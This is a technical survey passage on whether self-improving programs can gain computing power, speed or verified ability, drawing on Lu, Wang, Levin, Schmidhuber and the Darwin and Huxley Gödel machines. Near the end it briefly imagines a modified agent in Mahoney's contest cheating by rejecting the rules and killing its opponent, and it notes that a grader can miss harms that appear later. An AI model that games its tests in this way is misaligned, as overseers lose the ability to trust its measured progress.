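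The third property is an increase in what the agent can compute at all. Suppose the predecessor can look up answers in a source A and the successor in a source B. The increase is strict if a program using B can work out everything in A and can also solve some yes-or-no problem that no program using A can solve. The programs in Mahoney's sequences are ordinary programs with no such source, so none of them can make this kind of increase. An agent can make one without changing its program if somebody gives it access to a stronger source.

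## State, stored code and outside information

A machine may give better answers after its program changes, something else in its memory changes, or it receives new data. Most real computers store the program in memory, so telling these changes apart requires defining the machine and its state.

### A machine that overwrites its instructions

A Turing machine's table of rules stays fixed throughout a run. Only its state changes: the tape contents, the head position and the internal state. A stored-program machine keeps its instructions in the same numbered memory cells as its data, so one instruction can overwrite another. *Abstract Self Modifying Machines* (Godfroy, 2014) defines a program as something a machine can execute and data as something it can read and write. Languages such as C and Java keep programs separate from data, while Python can execute text that a program has just written.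 At the lowest level of a computer, any memory cell can hold either program or data.

Suppose a small stored-program machine keeps a running total, which starts at 0, and has three instructions. Each is a three-digit number whose last two digits are the address of a cell:

- 1 and an address: add the number in that cell to the total;
- 2 and an address: add 1 to the number in that cell;
- 3 and an address: continue from that cell.

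Cells 00, 01 and 02 contain the program 110, 200, 300, and cells 10, 11 and 12 contain the data 4, 7 and 5. The machine starts at cell 00 and moves to the next cell unless an instruction sends it elsewhere.

| Step | Instruction | Cell 00 afterwards | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110: add cell 10 to the total | 110 | 4 |
| 2 | 200: add 1 to cell 00 | 111 | 4 |
| 3 | 300: continue from cell 00 | 111 | 4 |
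| 4 | 111: add cell 11 to the total | 111 | 11 |
| 5 | 200: add 1 to cell 00 | 112 | 11 |
| 6 | 300: continue from cell 00 | 112 | 11 |
| 7 | 112: add cell 12 to the total | 112 | 16 |

The program adds up a list by altering its own first instruction. On the ninetieth pass it adds cell 99, and the number in cell 00 then rises from 199 to 200, which is no longer an instruction to add. Within two more passes the machine has also altered cell 02. From then on it runs a loop that no programmer wrote, alternating between cells 01 and 02 and only increasing the number in cell 00.

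The state of this machine consists of the contents of every cell, the running total and the address of the next instruction. This includes the program but not the meanings of the digits 1, 2 and 3, which the wiring fixes and no instruction can change.

A Turing machine with a fixed table can simulate all this. Its tape holds the other machine's state as a line of text:

```
next 00; total 0; 00: 110; 01: 200; 02: 300; 10: 4; 11: 7; 12: 5
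```

It then repeats four steps:

1. Read the address after "next" and compare it, digit by digit, with the address of each cell until one matches.
2. Read the first digit of the instruction there, and go to the internal state for adding, increasing or continuing elsewhere.
3. Find the cell that the last two digits refer to and carry out the operation, moving the rest of the text to the right if a number has become longer.
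4. Write the address of the next instruction after "next".

After one cycle the line begins "next 01; total 4", and after two it contains "00: 111". The simulated program has changed without any change to the rules that simulate it. The simulation is slow because the head travels along the text many times in each cycle, but it gives the same results. A stored-program machine can also simulate a Turing machine by storing the Turing machine's rules as data, if it has unlimited memory and an instruction that tests whether a number is zero. The two kinds of machine therefore compute exactly the same functions.

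### What a self-modifying program means

Malicious software often modifies itself to hide its real code, which appears in memory only while the program runs. Antivirus researchers then have to ask whether the program is the text they can see or the text it hides. To settle this, Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey (2009), in *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs*, gave such programs an operational semantics, which defines a program's meaning by the steps that lead from each state to the next. They proved that a procedure can convert self-modifying programs into ones that do not modify themselves.

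One easy way to do this is to build the initial memory contents into the simulator above as fixed text, which the s-m-n theorem allows. This gives an ordinary program that produces the same output and never changes its own rules. As far as the final results are concerned, this supports Denis, who had called self-rewriting an illusion. It is little help to an antivirus researcher, because the hidden code stays just as hard to read. The framework in *Abstract Self Modifying Machines* keeps more of the detail by dividing memory into code and data, with explicit steps that turn one into the other.

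A program that cannot modify itself may be far larger than an equivalent one that can. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* describes machines with a stack and a finite set of rules, some of which change the set of rules in force. With r rules, at most 2ʳ sets can be in force. A stack machine whose rules do not change can record the current set in its internal state, but it may need 2ʳ times as many states, or about a million times as many for 20 rules.

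Self-modification can add computing power to a machine that is too weak to simulate it. Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, studied Ianov schemata, which are outlines of programs that fix the order of tests and actions but leave open what each one does. He showed how to turn a self-modifying schema into an equivalent ordinary one. But certain programs that grow as they run have no equivalent schema, because growth gives them unlimited memory, which a schema lacks. A Turing machine already has unlimited tape, so it gains no power this way. Morse (2018), in *Pure Infinitely Self-Modifying Code is Realizable and Turing-complete*, described a machine with no separate data. Its instructions only modify other instructions, but it can still compute anything a Turing machine can.

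A program can also edit its own text by ordinary computation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* gives a lemma about programs that, like the two-line program that prints itself, consist of a body and a quoted description of that body. To apply a list of edits to itself, the program edits the body and regenerates the description to match. This always finishes, and for any list of edits it is a computable function from one text to another. Many AI systems may not need to edit themselves this way. As *is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* points out, systems written in languages such as Lisp or Prolog typically keep their goals and some of their algorithms as data, so it is unclear whether they would have to rewrite any code to improve themselves.

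### What revision cannot add

A program might also revise the part of itself that makes the revisions. Chien-Ping Lu's *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows that this adds nothing to what the process can compute.

Let A be a set of natural numbers, and suppose programs can look up whether any given number is in A while they run. A yes-or-no task is computable from A if some such program gives the correct answer for every input. If A is something simple, like the even numbers, these are the same tasks that ordinary programs can perform. If A is the set of programs that halt, these tasks also include the halting problem.

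Lu's definition of the state includes the problem-solver, its memory and stored data, the training procedure, the evaluator, the improver and the history of the run. A transition rule T, computable from A, turns each state into the next:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ).

T might run the current improver on the rest of the state and install the result as the next improver. Everything in the state can change this way, but T stays fixed, like the wiring of the stored-program machine.

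If the process always halts with the right answer to some task, that task is computable from A, because a single program with access to A can compute the initial state, apply T repeatedly and return the final answer. This holds however many revisions each input takes. If T also produces problem-solvers, each one that always halts with an answer performs a task computable from A. No such process can decide the halting problem for programs with access to A, because Turing's argument applies to those programs too.

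The process has to include the choice of a problem-solver. For any single instance of the halting problem, either a program that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct. All the difficulty lies in choosing between them, so the simplicity of each chosen program proves nothing.

Lu also considers processes that never announce a final answer. To guess whether a program halts, a machine can answer "no" while it simulates the program, and change to "yes" if the simulation stops. It changes its answer at most once, and the answer is right from some point on. In this weaker sense, a self-revising program can eventually be right about every instance of a problem that no program can decide. But a "no" may still change, and no procedure can always pick a moment when the current answer is right, because that would make the problem decidable.

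New resources can extend what is computable, and Lu accounts for them with a join. The join of A and E contains 2n for each n in A and 2n + 1 for each n in E. A program can therefore consult both sets through one source, and whatever the process decides is computable from the join. If E is already computable from A, the join makes nothing new computable.

A fixed finite string, whatever its source, doesn't extend the set of tasks that programs can perform, because a programmer can copy it into the program. This is true of a single password and of a trillion words of training data, although stored text may save a great deal of time. An endless supply of strings, with a different one for each input, can extend the set, because the rule that selects them may be uncomputable. For example, let Eⱼ contain every number if program j halts and no number if it doesn't. Each of these sets is trivial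 to decide, but a program that can look up any of them by its index can solve the halting problem.

### Whether a program could solve the problem all along

Yampolskiy argues that no program can make itself able to solve a new problem. The argument can be made exact by treating ability as a property of a machine's state. Suppose a machine without outside data goes from state s to state s′ in k steps, and from s′ it would solve problem X in b steps. Then from s it solves X in k + b steps. Yampolskiy is therefore right if ability means everything the machine would eventually achieve from its current state, since the machine could already solve X in state s.

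The argument fails when there is a time limit of b steps. Lu gives the example of a program that stores answers to a computable task in a table. Suppose a slow method takes 10,000 steps per question and the user waits for only 1,000. If the machine first spends ten million steps working out the first thousand answers, it can then look up any of them in 100 steps, so it can answer question 500 in time, which it could not do before. The table can grow forever without the machine performing any task that was not already computable, and if the table counts as data, the program has not changed.

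In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky mocks the idea that a system must be as smart as whatever it builds, saying it would mean "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". He compares systems by what they can do in a given period, which is necessary when time is limited. But stored work does not always save time. Yampolskiy notes that for some formally defined classes of problems, already having a solution to a similar case does not make it easier to find the best solution.

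His argument also assumes that the machine receives nothing from outside between s and s′. If someone gives it a password during that time, it can open a file that it could previously have opened only by guessing.

### What counts as outside information

Mahoney required that recursive self-improvement use only information available at the start, but his own examples do not fit this condition. He counted genetic engineering for larger brains as self-improvement, although biologists would need experiments, which bring in new data. A program that learns chess by playing against itself needs only the rules, yet he excluded machine learning. Such a program also meets his requirement that the agent can compute its goal and test its own progress.

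Whether information counts as outside depends on what the baseline resource A includes. A laboratory's results are not outside information if its experiments belong to A; otherwise, they have to enter through the join. Lu adds that help can arrive when people build a system, while it learns, or while it works. A program that no longer consults its teacher may still depend on what the teacher told it earlier.

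Some information can only come from outside. If two situations look exactly the same to a program but call for different answers, no rule can give the right answer in both, however much computation it uses. Lu's example is a person who privately chooses one of two goals. The program cannot work out which, but one truthful bit from the person is enough, and no further help is needed. This partly answers Yampolskiy's question whether self-improvement can take place in a sealed system, which matters to anyone who wants to experiment with it safely. With enough time, a sealed program can find any fact that some computation would establish, but it cannot learn the person's choice.

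McCabe was right that the limit on complexity does not apply to a device that receives outside input. A machine that records 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly gains about 1,000 bits of complexity, far more than a closed line of programs could gain in practice, but the tosses would not necessarily make it better at anything.

Ordinary coin tosses may count as part of a closed system. *Quantum Mechanics and Algorithmic Randomness*, a letter whose abstract Anders Sandberg posted to a mailing list in 2002, argues that the complexity of a long series of such tosses lies almost entirely in the initial conditions. If the starting state includes those conditions, the tosses add hardly any new information. The letter argues that the bits from a quantum coin, by contrast, are almost certainly random in the algorithmic sense. Lu likewise treats a pseudorandom generator as part of the state and an infinite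 random tape as an additional resource.

Coin tosses do not help a machine decide more problems if it has to be reliable. Suppose a machine with a fair coin answers every instance of a task correctly with probability at least two thirds. An ordinary program can perform the same task without a coin, though it may take far longer. It follows all possible sequences of tosses in parallel and waits until sequences with a total probability of more than one half have led to the same answer. That answer must be right, because the wrong one has probability at most one third.

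Yudkowsky imagined a more useful input, a light in the sky that flashes to show whether each program halts. In Lu's terms the light is a resource E, and a machine that repeats the light's answers would decide the halting problem without any change to its code. But the machine could not confirm that the light was right, because in general it could not check an answer that a program never halts. As Yudkowsky put it, the machine would have to have been built with faith in the light. Lu proves that any finite record of answers is consistent with both a computable source and an uncomputable one.

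### When a learner can do without its teacher

A similar difficulty arises with ordinary teachers. Lu describes a learner that must discover a rule about whole numbers. The rule counts the ones among certain binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The learner knows only the last three digits can matter, but not which of them the rule counts. This leaves eight possible rules, including the one that counts no digits and always gives 0.

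Suppose the true rule counts the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and then about 1.

| Number | Last three digits | Teacher's answer | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 1 |

The question about 6 was redundant. Adding 011 and 101 digit by digit without carrying gives 110, so under every possible rule the answer for 6 is the sum of the answers for 3 and 5, again without carrying. In linear algebra terms, the three questions have rank two, because only two of them are independent. A rule that counts only the first of the three digits would predict all three answers correctly, but it gives 0 for the number 1, where the correct answer is 1. The question about 1 is independent of the others and leaves a single rule. The learner can now answer for every whole number without the teacher.

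Lu's protocol lets the learner rewrite the program that chooses its questions. A protected check rejects any question whose answer already follows from earlier answers, such as the one about 6, and replaces it with an independent one from a prepared list. The learner then finishes after at most three questions. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four of the eight rules.

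The learner can tell that it has finished only because somebody told it that only the last three digits matter. No general procedure can supply this kind of specification. Suppose a rule may depend on just one feature of a number n, which is 1 if program e halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. The rule either gives the value of this feature or always gives 0. If e never halts, these two possible rules agree everywhere and the learner needs no teacher, but if e halts, they differ and the learner needs one answer. A procedure that could always work out the number of independent questions needed would therefore solve the halting problem. For the same reason, no procedure can take any two programs that always halt and produce a finite list of questions that is sure to reveal any difference between them. If the programs are guaranteed to differ, a simple search will find a question that shows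 it.

In practice, a learner may accept a small risk of error. Lu tested several rules for deciding when to dismiss the teacher. One was to do so once the learner's predictions stopped changing. When one question in ten came from the full range of inputs and the rest from a limited part of it, following this rule meant dismissing the teacher too early in 193 of 600 trials, leaving an error rate above 2 per cent.

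Another experiment tested whether self-revision was worth the computation it required. Lu changed the common questions partway through and recorded the average share of answers the learner had settled as it went along. With 12 digits, a program that revised its own order of questions averaged 49.7 per cent after the change, against 9.4 per cent for one that kept its old order. But a simple fixed method, which always chose the question that settled the most cases in the current sample, averaged 53.2 per cent. It needed about 1,600 elementary operations per task, while the self-revising program needed about 20,000. These are small artificial tasks, so the results reveal little about larger AI systems, but they show that a self-revising program can perform worse than a good fixed one.

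### Speed without a limit

A program can become faster even if its resources stay the same. A constant factor is easy to gain in theory, because a Turing machine that packs several symbols into one can do the same work in fewer steps. A program that optimises code for speed can also optimise its own source code but, like Yudkowsky's compiler, it soon stops getting faster. Yampolskiy imagines gains of 20 per cent, then 3 per cent and, after a few more rounds, none.

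Some tasks, however, have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 for every measure of cost that satisfies two axioms, which Lance Fortnow sets out in *Favorite Theorems* (2005). The cost must have a value exactly when the program halts, and a procedure must be able to decide whether a given program has a given cost on a given input. Time and memory both qualify. Blum's speed-up theorem states that for every computable function r there is a yes-or-no task with the following property. For any program M that performs the task, there is another program N that performs it, such that

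r(x, cost of N on x) ≤ cost of M on x

for all but finitely many inputs x. If r raises 2 to the power of N's cost, any program that takes t steps has a rival that takes at most log₂ t steps. The rival has a faster rival of its own, and so on forever. On an input that takes the first program 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, the next three might take 65,536, 16 and 4.

The number of steps on a single input is a whole number, so it cannot keep falling forever. Each input must eventually be one of the exceptions to the speedup, and someone with one particular question to answer cannot benefit from the whole series. Still, no single program for such a task can outdo all the others in the way the squaring program outdid Mahoney's sequence t + n, because for every program there is a faster one.

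Blum's proof shows only that such tasks exist, and a commenter on Fortnow's post called them "weird". Another commenter gave a more familiar example, multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The usual method needs n³ multiplications of single numbers, and Volker Strassen found one that needs about n^2.81. According to the commenter, Coppersmith and Winograd proved that no finite set of identities like Strassen's attains the lowest possible exponent, so there is always a better method of this type, although the gains are far smaller than those in Blum's proof.

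Finding the faster programs is a separate problem. Blum (1971), in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, proved that no procedure can turn every program for a given task into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. This also applies to a process that revises its own methods, since it is still a single procedure. For a large class of tasks, however, Blum showed that a procedure can turn any program into one that is faster on infinitely many inputs.

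Suppose a self-improving program did produce an endless series of programs for one of Blum's tasks, each exponentially faster than the last on all but finitely many inputs. A fixed program could still compete with it by generating the series itself. On an input of n digits, the fixed program would spend n steps generating as many members as it could, run them in parallel, and give the first answer any of them produced. This would take roughly n times as long as running the fastest of them alone. If every program for the task has to read its whole input, this delay is small compared with an exponential gain, so the fixed program would be faster than any given member of the series on long enough inputs.

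## The set of possible successors and how it is searched

Each program in Mahoney's sequence t + n has exactly one possible successor, the same program with n + 1, so it has nothing to search. A program that has to find its successor must search a set of candidates, and the choice of set determines what anyone can prove. If every program is a candidate, the process may reach anything computable, but no procedure can test every candidate for improvement. If the candidates form a finite list, one of them is the best and improvement must end. If the present program can only make small edits to itself, the process may stop at a program that no small edit improves. If the present program gives each candidate a probability, one can calculate the average search time.

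A finite list does not remove every difficulty. Suppose a teacher has a rule in mind and one of N listed programs computes it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows that a learner can find a correct program with at most N − 1 answers from the teacher. The learner asks only about inputs on which the remaining programs disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one program. But the learner needs a list of inputs that is sure to reveal any difference between the programs, and, as noted earlier, no general procedure can supply one.

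### Wang's model

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) starts with a finite set of programs and a score for each, where lower is better. At each step, the current program generates a program from the set. If the new program has a lower score, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the current program stays and generates again. Wang assumes that each program generates candidates with fixed probabilities, whatever happened earlier, so the model reduces a program to a row of probabilities.

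The score is supposed to measure how well a program leads to good programs. Wang designates one program as the best and defines every other program's score as the expected number of steps to reach it. This looks circular, because the number of steps depends on which candidates the process accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoids the circle by assigning the scores in increasing order, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest routes on a map. The paper's example has four programs:

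| Program | Probability of p₁ | of p₂ | of p₃ | of p₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| p₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4/3 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8/3 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | about 3.057 |

The best program, p₁, gets a score of 0. If the others accept only p₁, then p₂ takes 1/0.75 = 4/3 steps on average to reach it, p₃ takes 1/0.25 = 4, and p₄ never reaches it. The smallest average is p₂'s, so its score is 4/3.

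Now p₃ and p₄ may accept p₂ as well. p₃ generates p₁ or p₂ half the time, so a replacement takes two steps on average. Half of these replacements are p₂, which needs another 4/3 steps, so the total is 2 + ½ × 4/3 = 8/3. p₄ takes an average of 1/0.58, or about 1.724, steps to generate p₂, and adding 4/3 gives about 3.057. Since 8/3 is smaller, p₃ gets its score next. p₄ never generates p₃, so its total stays at 3.057. p₄ is more likely than p₃ to generate an improvement at the next step (58 per cent against 50), but its score is worse because it cannot generate p₁ directly.

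Scores never need correction once assigned. Suppose a program without a score would need E steps, and the program that has just received a score needs S, which is no larger. If the unscored program may now accept the scored one, its expected number of steps becomes a weighted average of E and S. That average is at least S, so the unscored program still cannot rank ahead of the scored one.

In *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, a course-wiki version of the same work, Wang guessed that this score might be optimal and unique. It is optimal because it accepts a candidate exactly when doing so shortens the expected remaining search, and no other acceptance rule can do better on average. The ranking is also unique if ties are forbidden. If ties are allowed, a score of 0 for the best program and 1 for all the others also meets Wang's condition, but p₃ then needs 4 steps instead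 of 8/3.

Wang then simulated sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs, with ten sets of each size. The starting program generated all programs with equal probability. Each of the others had between 10 and 100 possible successors, chosen at random and randomly weighted. The expected number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the set's size. A straight line fitted this relation with an R-squared of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit. All 100 runs on one set of 2²⁰ programs reached the best program.

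The random links explain much of this speed. A program has 55 possible successors on average, so about 55 programs can generate the best one. About 3,025 (55²) can reach it in two replacements, about 166,000 can in three, and almost all programs in a set of a million can in four. Real programs need not be linked at random. If the same set formed a chain in which each program could generate only the next, reaching the best one could take a million steps.

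Wang concedes that computing the scores takes longer than trying every program. The computation also starts from the best program, so that program must already be known. Wang therefore proves that scores that would guide the search perfectly exist, but gives no useful way to obtain them. Wang suggests judging programs by their performance on program-design tasks instead, and leaves open how the process behaves when the score is biased or noisy.

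The finite set also rules out endless improvement. Every replacement lowers the score, so a set of n programs allows at most n − 1 replacements. An infinite improving sequence like Mahoney's needs an infinite set.

### Levin's search through all programs

Leonid Levin published a method for searching all programs in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes it as running all programs in parallel and giving a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total time. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the fractions at or below 1. The search checks each output and stops at the first correct solution. If running a program of l bits and checking its correct solution takes t steps in total, the search takes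 at most 2ˡ × t steps.

Suppose t is 1,000 and the computer carries out a billion steps a second. The search then takes at most about one second to find a 20-bit program, about 36 years to find a 50-bit program, and about 40 million billion years to find a 100-bit program. The search never has to decide whether a program halts, because a program that runs forever uses only its own share of the time.

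Levin search limits how much self-improvement can gain on problems of this kind. Suppose a seed of l bits starts a line of self-rewriting programs, with no outside information, and some descendant solves the problem. The seed and its descendants count as one program of about l bits, so Levin search is slower than the whole line by a factor of at most about 2ˡ. The factor does not depend on the problem's size, but for a seed of a million bits it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the guarantee has no practical value.

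Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes Levin's own joke about such factors: "Only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite." Hutter reduced the factor to 5 by also searching for proofs that candidate programs are correct and fast, but his method adds a fixed amount of running time that can be just as large.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubts that the factors have to be so large. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet they prove theorems, so he thinks they must contain some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He notes that every bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time. The choice of universal machine, which changes Kolmogorov complexity by only a constant, can therefore determine whether a search is feasible. His argument makes a better method plausible, but he does not describe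 one.

### Keeping earlier solutions

Levin search starts afresh with every problem, whereas Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) permanently stores each successful program. Given a new task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and half on programs with any beginning. Programs of both kinds can call stored programs, or copy and edit them.

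If a new solution would take 60 bits to write from scratch but only 30 bits with calls to stored code, the search factor falls from 2⁶⁰ to 2³⁰, or by a factor of about a billion. If the stored code is useless, the search slows only slightly, because half its time still goes to other programs. Schmidhuber estimates that OOPS is only about eight times slower than an ideal search that starts from the same probabilities.

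OOPS runs each program while still writing it. The part written so far can change the probabilities of the next instructions, and therefore how the search continues. As in Wang's model, the current program defines a distribution over what comes next, but in OOPS the possible continuations are unlimited.

Schmidhuber first gave OOPS the task of writing k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, Denis's example from 2008, for up to 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves. By reusing the earlier program, OOPS found a beginning for the new one that changed the probabilities of what could follow, and this made the search 1,000 times faster.

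OOPS did improve its own search method, but Schmidhuber chose the easier task to teach it about recursion. Under Mahoney's stricter standard of September 2008, the choice of tasks counts as outside information. Schmidhuber also expects useful pieces of code to become harder to find as the store grows.

### Agents with finitely many states

More questions have computable answers when the machines are simpler. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers use Moore machines, which have a finite number of states and no tape. In each cycle, a Moore machine reads a symbol, moves to the state given by its table, and outputs that state's symbol. The agent and its environment are both Moore machines, and each reads the other's output. The environment does not wait while the agent calculates, so an agent can do better by choosing better actions, which the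 paper calls adaptation, or by choosing the same actions sooner, which it calls self-improvement.

The number of states measures an agent's complexity. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure is computable, and a program can find the smallest machine with a given behaviour. Performance is also computable. For example, an agent with 8 states and an environment with 5 have only 40 combined states, so their joint run begins to repeat within 40 steps, which lets a program calculate the agent's long-run average score exactly.

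Zimmermann and colleagues define an agent's loss in an environment as the gap between its score and the best score any agent in the set achieves there. A "Gödel agent" is one whose largest loss across environments is as small as possible. If the best possible score is 10 in each of two environments, an agent that scores 10 and 2 has a largest loss of 8. An agent that scores 7 and 6 has a largest loss of 4, so it is better by this standard.

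A finite set of agents always contains a Gödel agent. An infinite set may not contain one, because the agents' largest losses could be 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, with no smallest value. If scores are bounded, then for any chosen distance, there is still an agent whose largest loss is within that distance of the limit.

In a small experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues tested 100,000 random agents of each size, from 2 to 8 states, in 500 random environments. The smallest worst-case loss fell as the number of states rose, but by less each time. These environments require six inputs and four outputs, so there are 65,536 possible tables for a two-state agent and about 10⁴⁸ for an eight-state one. The sample therefore included most of the two-state agents but almost none of the eight-state agents, and the best eight-state agent may be far better than the best one sampled.

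### Small edits

Programmers usually improve a program by editing it, so a model may allow only successors that differ from the current program in a few places. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, represent a program as L binary digits, each standing for one design choice, and count the number of digits, d, that differ from an ideal program's. A task requires k of the digits to be right, and the program passes it with probability ((L − d)/L)ᵏ. With 100 digits and k = 3, the program passes about 51 per cent of tasks when 20 digits are wrong and about 73 per cent when 10 are.

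In this model, correcting any wrong digit brings the program closer to the ideal, so there are no dead ends. In real programs, the effect of one edit can depend on another. Suppose a program with digits 00 scores 2, those with 01 and 10 score 1, and the one with 11 scores 3. A process that changes one digit at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at 00, although a better program is two edits away. Even without dead ends, tests can fail to detect progress, because a task that depends on two wrong digits still fails after one of them has been corrected.

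A long series of small edits can also produce a learner that is too flexible for its data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It raises the degree of the polynomial by one whenever this improves its results on the data it has. But a polynomial of degree 49 can fit any labelling of 50 different numbers, including a random one, so a perfect fit at that degree is no evidence that the learner will classify new numbers correctly.

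A learner keeps its guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever process generates them, exactly when the whole set of rules it can reach has bounded capacity. Capacity means the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Finite capacity at each stage is not enough. For example, polynomials of any fixed degree have finite capacity, but the set of polynomials of all degrees has infinite capacity. Capping the degree restores the guarantee but excludes any better rule above the cap. A learner without the guarantee may still do well on the data it encounters.

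### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Since 2025, researchers have applied this kind of search to coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit files and run commands. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts with one agent, which edits its own code to produce others. The system tests each new agent on programming tasks and keeps them all in an archive, from which it chooses the next parent. The language model makes the edits unpredictable, so each agent in effect defines a probability distribution over its successors. The agent only partly controls this distribution, because a fixed, handwritten procedure generates the instructions for each change. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable too.

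The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with good test results, but an agent that programs well may produce poor successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its descendants. Their measure, "clade-metaproductivity", is the expected quality of the best agent in a clade (an agent and all its descendants) when the budget runs out. The 2018 model applies the same idea with a different score, the expected number of steps to the best program. The 2026 paper does not cite that model, although both list a Wenyi Wang as first author.

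Nobody can compute this measure exactly, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it as the share of tests that the whole clade has passed. Suppose agent A has passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants 4 of 20, while agent B has passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 14 of 20. A itself did better than B, but A's clade has passed 10 of 30 tests and B's has passed 18 of 30, so the system is more likely to choose B as a parent. It chooses partly at random, so that agents with few tests can still be picked. It also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further.

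This replaces Wang's precomputed score with one that is practical to compute during the search. The paper also proves that the exact measure would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. It holds for much the same reason that Wang's score is optimal, namely that the best available rule is to accept a change whenever it improves the expected final outcome. The theorem does not cover the estimate, which averages over a clade instead of predicting its best member.

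In experiments on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the success of an agent's descendants, compared with 0.44 or less for the agent's own results. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the correlations were closer, at 0.51 for the estimate and 0.44 for the agent's own results. The best agent solved 56.7 per cent of the tasks, up from 40 per cent at the start, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent with more than twice the computing time. The two systems differ by only two tasks out of 60, so the reduction in computing time is the clearer result.

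In August 2026 Liu and colleagues kept this way of choosing parents but changed how an agent edits itself. Their system shows the agent its attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task, instead of a single failure. With the same number of tests and edits and a newer language model, it raised the score on a set of programming exercises from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 per cent. In this comparison, changing the candidates a parent was likely to produce made a large difference.

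## Testing whether a successor is better

Every search in the previous section needs some way to tell whether a candidate is better. Mahoney doubted that a program could have one, arguing in June 2008 that an agent able to reliably test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. In October 2009 Mahoney repeated the argument on SL4 and asked how a less intelligent tester would know that the answers were right.

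For some questions, a tester can check an answer without being able to find it. A member called Luke gave the example of RSA, an encryption method that is secure only while factoring large numbers is difficult. To set such a puzzle, a tester picks two random 1,000-digit prime numbers and multiplies them. An ordinary computer can do this in very little time, because about one in 1,150 odd numbers of that length is prime and quick tests for primes exist. No known method would let the same computer recover the primes from their product, but anyone given the primes can check them by multiplying.

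Mahoney replied by imagining an AI that answers, "I can't tell you for 10¹⁰⁰ years", and claims that no faster algorithm exists. He was right that nobody would know whether this was true, but we can compare two agents without knowing how fast the best possible algorithm is. If a child factors the number in an hour and its parent fails to, the child did better on that puzzle.

Mathematical proofs are another example. A proof checker is a fairly simple program that confirms each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that there is now a computer-generated formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with million-dollar prizes. A proof checker can check that proof even though it could not have found it.

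Mahoney's argument therefore fails as a general claim, though many abilities have no such check. Luke also suggested asking an AI to make a hallucinogenic drug from standard laboratory ingredients, then taking the drug and grading the AI an hour later. The grader would need no knowledge of chemistry, but would miss any harm that appeared the next day.

### Contests between parent and child

On 20 June 2008, Mahoney proposed tests that are hard to solve but easy to check. He listed factoring, chess, theorem-proving, subset-sum (finding numbers in a given list that add up to 0), and writing a shorter program that outputs a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. Mahoney (2008) described the contest most clearly on the AGI list in September. An agent chooses a type of puzzle, generates a random example, and races randomly modified copies of itself to solve it; the loser dies. No outside fitness function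 is necessary, because the parent chooses the goal and measures progress towards it.

He saw problems with his own proposal. In a chess contest, a random change might produce a child that rejects the rules and kills its opponent after losing its queen. Even without cheating, improvement would end once the agents had solved chess. A chess match also compares only two players, so if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a line of winners can cycle without getting any better. The Wikipedia test also has a limit, because no program that outputs the snapshot can be shorter than the snapshot's Kolmogorov complexity. Factoring has no such limit, because the numbers can always get longer.

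Mahoney's next objection was that a hard problem can have easy examples. In the subset-sum problem, a list that contains both 1 and −1 obviously has a subset that sums to zero, and a list of positive numbers obviously has none. An agent that sets puzzles must avoid easy examples like these. More intelligent agents will find subtler shortcuts, so the agent that sets the puzzles must improve too. But the race rewards agents only for solving puzzles. Mahoney concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

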